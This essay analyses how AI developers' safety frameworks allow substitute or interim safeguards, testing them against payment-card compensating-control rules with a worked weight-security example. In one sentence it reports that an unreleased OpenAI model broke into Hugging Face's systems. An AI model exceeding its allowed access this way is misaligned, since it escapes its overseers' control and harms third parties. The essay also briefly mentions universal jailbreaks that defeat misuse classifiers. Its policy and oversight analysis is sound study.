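Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model had to meet ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic could not rule this out. ASL-3 had a deployment standard to protect against misuse and a security standard to protect against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

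Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed interim measures if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and the company was "unable to implement" them immediately. These measures had to provide "the same level of assurance as the relevant ASL-3 Standard" but be faster or simpler to put in place. The policy did not require a reason for the delay. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve the measures. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company, but did not need approval from either.

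For misuse, the same level of assurance may be fairly easy to reach. Suppose Anthropic has a new model but has not finished the filter that separates dangerous biology questions from ordinary ones. It could block every answer about viruses, or pass all such questions to an older, weaker model. Either could be as safe as the finished filter, but students and doctors would get worse answers or none. The policy listed both measures as examples, along with more sensitive monitoring. Under the policy, Anthropic was to choose, among the options that were safe enough, whichever changed customers' experience least. That is reasonable, but it favors the option with the smallest margin of safety.

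For security, the policy's only example was to store the weights in an isolated, single-purpose network "that meets the ASL-3 Standard". This is hardly a substitute, since Anthropic would be applying the full standard to a smaller network.

Anthropic had to act "promptly" but could keep interim measures in place, with no end date, until the proper safeguards were ready. If it could not find adequate interim measures, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It expected this to be rare.

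The policy's rule on training might have been a better incentive to finish safeguards than a deadline, because an AI company that cannot train better models soon falls behind. Anthropic could not train a model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until it had implemented that standard. On a literal reading, an interim measure would not have lifted the ban. But the rule covered only security, so Anthropic could keep training with its misuse safeguards unfinished.

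The policy was weakest on public disclosure. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its safeguards when it released a model and to report periodically on "implementation challenges", but the policy did not specifically require it to announce an interim measure.

A separate clause allowed a more permanent substitute. Anthropic could give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and restricted access, provided equivalent assurance. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might need answers that the filters would block. Anthropic used the payment-card term only for this case, writing in non-binding plans from October 2024 that its vetting of partners would "act as a compensating control". It would make this substitution because of the customer's needs, though, even if the safeguard itself was ready and working.

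### The standard that changed eight days before its first use

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not determined that the model needed ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the safeguards as an implementation of the full standard, so the company apparently did not rely on the interim clause.

But on 14 May it had narrowed the security standard. Until then, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded every insider working for a state, and every employee who had access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered an engineer with such access who wanted to sell a model to criminals.

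Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons-related capabilities comes from large numbers of people using a model without working safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft of the model's weights. It also said that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

The first point is convincing, since anyone with an account can try to find a jailbreak. The second is less convincing because, although there are few potential thieves, a single one could give everyone a copy without safeguards by posting the weights online.

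The timing has two plausible explanations, and the public documents fit both. Anthropic may have changed the wording because it found that it could not meet the old requirement. Or it may have studied the threat closely only when it was about to apply the standard, and concluded that the old requirement was too strict. Anthropic did require a second person to approve each employee's access to the weights, but it no longer had to show that this was enough to protect against insiders.

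Narrowing a requirement is different from substituting a safeguard. If Anthropic had kept the old wording and fallen short of it, it would have needed an interim measure with the same level of assurance, and it could not have trained stronger models until it met the standard. Changing the wording removed any gap there might have been, so Anthropic had no gap it was required to close.

Anthropic's board had to approve the change in consultation with the Trust, and the company had to publish it in a change log, where it also gave its reasons. The policy required less publicity for an interim measure.

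An earlier, minor change is easier to follow. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of its policy extended the deadline to six months because Anthropic had found that the shorter one led to rushed testing. The extension may well have been right, but a merchant that misses a website scan deadline under PCI DSS cannot extend the deadline itself.

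Anthropic's security still had gaps after the May 2025 change. Its list of future work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Most large companies could say the same, but Anthropic's report does not give the number of exceptions or describe what protected the systems in the meantime.

### What version 3 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that the highest levels might require safeguards no company could achieve alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

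The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit the company to those recommendations. It also no longer includes the interim-measures clause, which makes sense because a company doesn't need permission to replace a safeguard it has not promised.

Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, allows the measures to change as long as they stay "equally or more robust". This effectively lets Anthropic substitute one measure for another without having to give a reason or set an end date.

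For other safeguards, the main check is disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes its safeguards and any noteworthy departures from the previous report, including temporary ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. The board and the Trust must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

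This improves on the 2025 policy's public disclosure, but the standard for the safeguards themselves is looser. Anthropic promises only a "strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from adding much to the risk, and the promise does not cover temporary ones. It would have to report switching off part of its internal monitoring for a month if that was noteworthy, but the policy sets no standard for what should replace the monitoring.

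Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates, which it does not regard as hard commitments. It promises to try not to weaken goals just because it cannot achieve them. One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside testers in its reward program combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October 2026. So a voluntary date can work, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

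A developer can also rewrite the threshold that triggers a requirement. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold merely because research would be far slower without AI, as long as overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration. This is a defensible reading of the original purpose, but changing a threshold can postpone a safeguard as effectively as changing the safeguard itself.

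### OpenAI and Google

In its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, OpenAI promises not to deploy its most capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework lists safeguards only as examples, so OpenAI can accept any combination it considers sufficient.

The closest thing to an exception in OpenAI's framework applies when another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, provided that overall risk does not rise, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar exception in a footnote.

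These clauses let a company lower a requirement without adding a compensating control. The argument for them is that one company's restraint achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already available. That is partly true, but a second dangerous model gives attackers another one to try, and each company could cite the other's model to justify lowering its own requirements.

OpenAI's framework is stricter for models that reach its top risk level, "Critical". The safeguards it lists for that level include a halt to development, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The Critical level became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI decided that its upcoming model Astra might reach it for cybersecurity. Separately, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

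OpenAI responded partly by pausing work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for OpenAI's latest models. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many other tasks until they could meet new security requirements. Some of Astra's training continued because it already met the requirements.

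OpenAI also used something very like an interim measure. After the break-in, it stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a "more limited and secure path" for running code, then decided task by task what else could resume. It also expanded its monitoring. If an alert suggests a serious breach and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. This monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of what the monitored activity uses.

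At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and that the model needed stronger safeguards. When a company writes the detailed requirements for a level just as a model reaches it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company based them on the risk or on the safeguards its engineers had ready.

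Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which covers Google DeepMind's models, also links safeguards to levels of capability. Before release, the developers must make a case that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body decides whether the case is adequate. The framework does not seem to have a separate procedure for safeguards that are not ready. It may not need one for releases, because developers can use any safeguards that support an adequate case.

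### What the European code and California's law add

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a rule much closer to a compensating control. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists security measures and the objectives behind them. A developer may depart from a listed measure, for example because its computer systems are organized differently, but must then use "alternative security mitigations" that achieve the same objective.

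The alternative does not expire, and no regulator has to approve it in advance. The developer reports its safeguards to the European Commission's AI Office, and has to publish a summary only if the public needs it to assess or reduce the risk. Under the code, developers are also expected to plan for insider threats, so a company whose framework leaves out insider threats might still have to address them in Europe.

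California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The law does not specify which safeguards they need. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any developer this requirement covers.

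Under SB 53, a developer that quietly replaced a promised safeguard could be breaking the law, unless its framework allowed the replacement. The developer can change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 may not cover the best-known promises either. Anthropic meets such laws through public documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves the legal definitions of catastrophic risk to such documents. Breaking the policy would probably not violate SB 53 in itself. But the law also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and that ban could apply to claims about the policy.

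The table sets out the clauses that let a developer use a different safeguard or a weaker one.

| Clause | Trigger | Standard | Who approves it | Does it expire? | What must the developer disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interim measures (2025) | ASL-3 safeguards needed but not ready | Same level of assurance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | When the full safeguards are ready | Plan to the board and Trust; no specific public notice |
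| Anthropic, trusted users (2025) | A user needs reduced safeguards | Equivalent assurance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, as part of ASL-3 | No, but yearly re-approval of ASL-3 safeguards | Public summary of safeguards |
| Anthropic, weapons protections (2026) | None | Equally or more robust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, through the Risk Report | No | Updates in Risk Reports |
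| OpenAI, adjusted requirements (2025) | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | No rise in overall risk | OpenAI's leadership | No fixed date | Public acknowledgment |
| EU code, alternative mitigations | Departure from a listed security measure | Same objective | Nobody in advance | No | Report to the AI Office; public summary in some cases |

### Waiting instead

A developer can also hold the model back until the safeguard is ready. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was doing this at two stages.

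Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident or concern prompted the delay. Amodei might extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

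The second was the general release of new frontier models, which Anthropic had paused until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" more capable models require. This pause has no end date.

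Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic might have released the models sooner with cruder filters that blocked whole subjects. It took a partial step of this kind internally, limiting employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Version 3.4 of the policy did not clearly require either delay. It commits Anthropic to hold back a model in a few situations that depend on its competitors, and otherwise only to "strongly consider" a pause. The delays are good evidence that a leading developer can tolerate a delay of a few weeks, but they do little to show that its framework would require one. A six-week delay is a substantial setback if, as Amodei believes, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

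*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes principles for a law on advanced AI. One option is to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds until their safeguards catch up. Such a law might not allow interim measures, depending on its wording.

For now, Anthropic decides how good the safeguards must be and whether they are good enough. It does not seem to have published a precise standard for ending either delay, so the public will have little to check when training resumes. Outside evaluators from METR and two other organizations, who now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, may be able to tell whether the safeguards have improved.

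## Would an AI developer's substitute pass the payment-card tests?

If a developer releases a model before a promised safeguard is ready, the substitute would usually fail the payment-card tests at the first step, because the developer could have waited. The developer has a better case when the model already exists and needs protection in the meantime. Even then, the developer would struggle to show that the substitute is good enough.

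### A worksheet for unencrypted weights

Suppose an AI company has promised in its safety framework that, before releasing a model that could significantly help a small group make a biological weapon, it will keep the model's weights encrypted, even while the model is running. The objective is to stop criminals or a lone employee from getting a usable copy of the weights. The framework already requires the company to give access only to staff who need it, to have a second person approve each access, and to keep logs.

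In February, tests show that a new model has reached this level. The company has announced that it will release the model on 1 April, but the encryption software will not be ready until September. The company proposes to restrict staff access and add monitoring until then, and it fills in the PCI DSS worksheet as a merchant would.

| Field | The company's entry | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Constraints | "Our encryption software will not be ready until September. We have announced the release for 1 April, and customers are expecting it." | No |
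| 2. Definition of compensating controls | "Only 20 employees can reach the weights, down from 200. A second person approves each access. A larger security team watches all traffic leaving our servers, day and night." | In part |
| 3. Objective | "Original: nobody can steal a usable copy of the weights. Substitute: fewer people can try, and we would notice." | No |
| 4. Identified risk | "An attacker who takes over one of the 20 accounts could copy the weights." | In part |
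| 5. Validation | "In March our security team tried to steal a dummy file and failed." | No |
| 6. Maintenance | "The head of security checks the access list every month. The substitute ends when the encryption is ready." | Nearly |

The first entry gives a reason why the company can't encrypt the running model in April, but no reason why it has to release the model then. In the second entry, the smaller access list and the extra monitoring might count as compensating controls, but the approval rule doesn't because the framework already requires it.

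The objective is too weak. If the company notices a theft only after the thief has a full copy, it has missed the original objective, just as an alarm alone is a poor substitute for a security update. The risk entry discloses the risk of stolen accounts but omits the release itself, which would put copies of the weights on many more servers. The validation consists of one test by the people who built the defense. The maintenance entry needs only a deadline for ending the substitute and a plan in case the encryption is delayed again.

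The company could strengthen its monitoring by capping how fast data can leave its servers. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and the cap is 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them. If staff reliably cut the connection within 30 minutes, the thief would get less than 2% of the weights. Together, the cap and the cutoff would prevent the theft, and a tester could check them fairly easily.

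The cap would be much less effective after a general release. If the company ran the model at 50 sites, each with its own cap, a thief who broke into all of them could take a different piece from each and finish in about 33 minutes. So the substitute might be adequate while a few researchers test a model on one isolated system, but inadequate once millions of people use it.

### Is a release date a constraint?

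The company could rewrite most of its entries, but the problem with the constraint is harder to fix. The argument against accepting a release date has five steps:

1. A compensating control needs a constraint that prevents the organization from meeting the requirement.
2. The developer's requirement is to have the safeguard before it releases the model.
3. The developer can meet this requirement by releasing the model later.
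4. The unfinished safeguard therefore doesn't prevent compliance. It only prevents compliance by the date the developer chose.
5. That date reflects the developer's planning or its customers' convenience, and O'Connor and Bloomfield told assessors that neither poor planning nor pleasing customers justifies a compensating control.

If these steps are right, a release date does not qualify.

The developer may not have planned poorly if it learned only in February how capable the model was, because capabilities are hard to predict. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, some organizations already use risk forecasts to plan when their safeguards must be ready. Even a developer that had no warning can still postpone the release.

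#### Delay has costs

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

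But cost alone is generally not a constraint under PCI DSS, and Anthropic could evidently afford to wait. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence that delays are cheap, and a small developer might go bankrupt if it missed a launch. An assessor could reasonably consider that developer's claim that it cannot afford to wait, as with the nearly insolvent shop that cannot get a loan. A leading developer with billions in revenue would have a hard time making the same claim.

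Delay also hurts people who would have benefited from the model, such as patients waiting for a treatment it might help discover. That could be a good reason to release the model and accept some extra risk, but PCI DSS does not count an accepted risk as compliance.

#### Rivals may proceed

Anthropic argues in its current policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

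The argument may be correct, but it concerns whether complying is wise, and the payment-card test is whether complying is possible. A shop isn't excused from patching its server because the shop next door hasn't patched its own. A rival's recklessness also doesn't make restricted access as good as encryption. At most, it justifies a lower requirement, which is how OpenAI's framework handles it.

The argument also depends on facts that the developer judges for itself. Under its policy, Anthropic would delay a highly capable model as needed if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. The delay would last at most until Anthropic no longer believed that it had a significant lead. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are close behind.

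Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, draws a different conclusion from the same pressure. He thinks competing companies should not be free to drop safeguards, and that governments should set common rules. Under those rules, a developer could not deploy a model that reached a certain level of risk if adequate safeguards were unavailable. This would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, at least among developers subject to the same rules.

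#### The model may already exist

A thief can steal weights that the developer has never released, so postponing the release doesn't remove the danger. If the developer's framework requires protection from the moment a model reaches the threshold, the developer can't comply by waiting. Its only other option may be to delete the model, so the constraint is real and a substitute makes sense.

But the constraint covers less than the developer might want. In the invented case, the company has no way to encrypt the model while it is running, but it could switch the model off and encrypt the stored file by ordinary means. It can therefore claim a constraint only for uses that need the model to run and can't wait, such as tests of how dangerous it is, which a few researchers could do on an isolated system. Serving customers would not qualify.

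An assessor should also ask whether the company could have foreseen the problem before it trained the model. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining shows that a developer can wait at that stage too. If the company forecast a high chance that the model would need encryption and went ahead with training without any, the constraint looks like poor planning.

#### A merchant could stop taking cards

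This reply challenges the third step of the argument. A shop with an unpatched server could comply by closing its tills until the update arrived. If being able to stop trading ruled out a constraint, no merchant would ever have one. A constraint in PCI DSS must therefore mean that the organization can't meet the requirement while it carries on its business, and a developer could make the same claim.

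The reply is correct about merchants, but the shop would lose its existing trade, whereas the developer would postpone a new product and could keep selling its current models. A closer comparison is a retailer that wants to open an online shop before finishing the shop's security. Appendix B doesn't explicitly rule out a compensating control in that case, but most people would tell the retailer to open later.

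A developer whose framework requires a safeguard "before release" has also promised to hold the model back until the safeguard is ready, so it can hardly treat that delay as an unforeseen obstacle. Merchants have made no such promise, since PCI DSS does not require them to stay closed until they have installed every update.

The reply is stronger for a model that people already rely on. Suppose new tests show that a model released a year ago is more dangerous than the developer thought, and hospitals now use it every day. Withdrawing it overnight would be much like making a shop stop taking payments. The developer could reasonably claim a constraint for the time it needs to add the safeguard or move those customers to another model.

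The argument against treating a release date as a constraint therefore still holds, but slightly more narrowly. An unfinished safeguard does not count as a constraint if the developer can comply by postponing the release of something new.

### Does the framework already require the substitute?

Restricted access and monitoring would have trouble passing the "above and beyond" test because they are such ordinary measures. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 security that included approval by more than one person for access to the weights, temporary access with as few permissions as possible, manual and automatic monitoring, and even fake model weights to catch intruders. If a framework required everything on such a list and one item was late, the developer could not offer the other items in its place.

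A developer could offer a stricter version of its existing rules as a substitute, but only the extra strictness would count. The invented company cut its access list from 200 people to 20. If all 200 had needed access for their work, the cut is a new restriction and could be part of a substitute. If 180 of them had never needed it, removing them only brings the company into line with its own rule. An assessor would need to see the old list and the reason each person was on it.

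The test is harder to apply to a framework that requires only a result. A developer that has promised to keep criminals from stealing its weights must already take every measure this requires, so no added measure clearly goes beyond the requirement. Anthropic's policy moved in this direction in October 2024, from specific ASL-3 safeguards to overall standards, according to its changelog.

### Similar to what?

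A merchant that uses another control in place of a security update at least knows what the update does. The AI company wants a substitute for software it has not finished, so nobody can test the two side by side.

The developer can still compare the encryption with the smaller access list one attack at a time. The encryption should stop an administrator who copies a server's memory. The smaller access list stops 180 of the 200 employees who might have tried this. Neither does much to stop an attacker who steals a customer's password and uses the model normally. This kind of comparison can reveal an obvious hole in a substitute, but it is less useful for deciding whether a substitute without one is strong enough.

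Testing the substitute would help, but a few successful defenses would be weak evidence that it works. If 10 independent teams tried to steal a dummy file and all failed, the true success rate for such teams could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 failures, the upper limit would be about 10%. Both figures apply to real thieves only if those thieves are no better than the testers, which is doubtful if they work for a government.

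The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore structured ways to estimate the remaining risk from tests of safeguards. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of five companies and found that none stated how much remaining risk it would accept or set out a plan to quantify it. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of a catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

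They reviewed versions from early 2025 or before, and most of these companies have since changed their frameworks. PCI DSS has no such numbers either, but businesses have been installing security updates and encrypting data for decades, and investigators have learned a lot from breaches about what happens without these measures. Nobody has comparable experience with the theft of a model that can help make a biological weapon.

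The payment-card test of "similar" protection also compares a substitute only with the safeguard the developer promised, so passing it does not show that the promised safeguard was good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a substitute could match the promised safeguard exactly and still leave far too much risk.

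### Where the two fields differ

The tests work in PCI DSS partly because merchants don't write them. Ayobami describes AI safety frameworks as "self-authored and self-enforced", so a developer that can't meet a requirement can rewrite it or reduce it to a recommendation for the industry. For example, Anthropic recommends roughly the second-highest of RAND's five security levels for AI that could help design new biological weapons, but commits only to protections at least as strong as its existing ones. If it developed such AI without the recommended security, it would have broken no promise and would have no unmet requirement to compensate for.

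Merchants also report to an acquirer, which can lose money if their security fails and can refuse a weak substitute. AI developers have no close equivalent, since they don't need advance approval for a substitute even from the European AI Office. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees. Those employees may notice a bad substitute and can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, but they can't reject the substitute as an acquirer could.

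Qualified assessors are scarce too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of firm that might do the work. Firms that test AI models, such as METR, knew the technology well but had no experience of compliance reviews. The big accounting firms had the opposite problem. Johnson reports that outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are working inside Anthropic. They may be gaining some experience, but there are far fewer of them than there are assessors in the payment-card industry's network of firms.

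The difference in harm matters most. A bank can cancel a stolen card and refund its customer, but nobody can recall stolen model weights once copies have spread. Collman and colleagues argue that most human projects have a limited worst case, but developers of advanced AI don't know how bad theirs could be. Assessors should therefore check the substitute before anyone relies on it, since a yearly review could come 11 months after the theft. They should also be less willing to accept a small shortfall. A rise in the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 4% may be tolerable for one shop's card numbers, but not for a model that could contribute to a pandemic.

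### The case for flexibility

Anthropic found that a fixed list of controls for future models is "overly rigid". This is a reasonable complaint, because developers write frameworks for models that don't exist yet, and a safeguard that looked essential two years ago may be useless against new attacks. The Frontier Model Forum also says the right safeguards depend on the model and how people access it. For example, a developer that publishes its model's weights can't rely on the same controls as one that keeps them on its own servers.

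Anthropic's first policy named placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could act on its own. By 2024 the company had tests it considered stronger, and it would have been silly to insist on the worse ones. It used the stronger tests and reported that doing so might have broken the letter of its policy.

But these are arguments for replacing a safeguard with a better one, which would fall under PCI DSS's customized approach. The invented company still plans to introduce encryption in September, which suggests that it thinks encryption is better than restricted access and monitoring.

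Flexibility also harms anyone who relied on the original promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the basic design principle of the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, and writes that the change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. A framework could avoid much of this harm by keeping its objectives fixed and letting the methods change. The objectives would have to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new method meets them.

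### Who could check a substitute?

Homewood and colleagues propose that independent reviewers check whether developers follow their frameworks. Anthropic and the AI company G42 had already committed to such reviews by May 2025. The paper distinguishes these compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough. The two are hard to separate for a compensating control, because a reviewer can't decide whether the company has complied without judging whether its substitute is about as good as the original.

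Under Anthropic's policy, the yearly outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that the right executives had approved a substitute, but would not address the main question of whether monitoring protected the weights as well as encryption would have.

The company's external reviews of Risk Reports are more promising. The reviewers publish their disagreements, can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and need the Trust's approval. They should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income, which partly addresses the problem of assessors wanting to keep their clients. But Anthropic has to commission a full review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A model's weights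 could need better protection long before the model crosses that threshold.

A review's value depends on what the reviewer can see. In the simplest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads documents such as organization charts and board minutes. It might find a policy that limits access to 20 people, but it couldn't tell whether the limit works. In the fullest version, reviewers also interview staff, read system logs and run their own tests. A developer that worries about reviewers leaking its secrets can keep the reviewers on its premises and record which files they open.

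*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also argues for access to non-public information and notes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. It proposes standard "AI Assurance Levels", which would clarify what a reader has to assume to trust an audit's conclusions. For a substitute safeguard, the levels could distinguish an audit that relied on the company's statement that 20 people have access from one in which the auditors tried to get in and failed.

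The reviewer's power matters as much as its access. A merchant can't simply disagree when its assessor rejects a substitute. Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers could delay some actions until they comply in key areas, but a developer might first choose which of the reviewer's findings it accepts. That choice may help persuade companies to try a first review, but it would make the review too weak for a compensating control, because the company could accept every finding except the one that delays its release.

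### What would a developer have to publish?

A merchant's customers see almost nothing about its compensating controls, so it may seem unfair to ask more of AI developers. But the merchant's acquirer sees the whole report. Until an outside body does the same job for AI, the public record has to make up for it. It would need at least the following:

- **The requirement as it stood before the developer found the gap.** Otherwise the developer could rewrite the requirement to fit the substitute.
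- **The constraint, and why waiting would not solve it.** The record should include the date when the developer first knew about the problem, so that readers can judge whether it planned poorly.
- **The uses that the substitute covers.** A substitute that is adequate for internal tests may not be adequate for a public release.
- **The substitute, and how it goes beyond what the framework already requires.** "We restricted access" is not enough without the size of the access list before and after.
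- **The comparison with the original safeguard.** This means the attacks that the developer considered, how the substitute performed against them, and the risk that remains.
- **An outside reviewer's verdict.** Readers need to know what the reviewer could see, who paid, and whether the reviewer could have said no.
- **An end date, and what the developer will do if it misses it.** For the invented company, this could be to switch the model off on 30 September unless the encryption is working.

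The developer can do all of this without publishing details that would help a thief. Publishing the number of people with access is harmless, and the reviewer can check the configuration in private. Anthropic already discloses each redaction in its Risk Reports, usually with a brief reason, and a developer could do the same.

The company's recent limit on employees' use of one model shows how much a typical announcement leaves out. Amodei's explanation, quoted by Johnson, describes the measures only in outline and omits the requirement, the test results and an end date. He had less to prove because he presented the limit as a delay and did not claim that it was as good as a finished safeguard. A developer that called the same limits a compensating control would be making that claim, and would need to publish the missing details.
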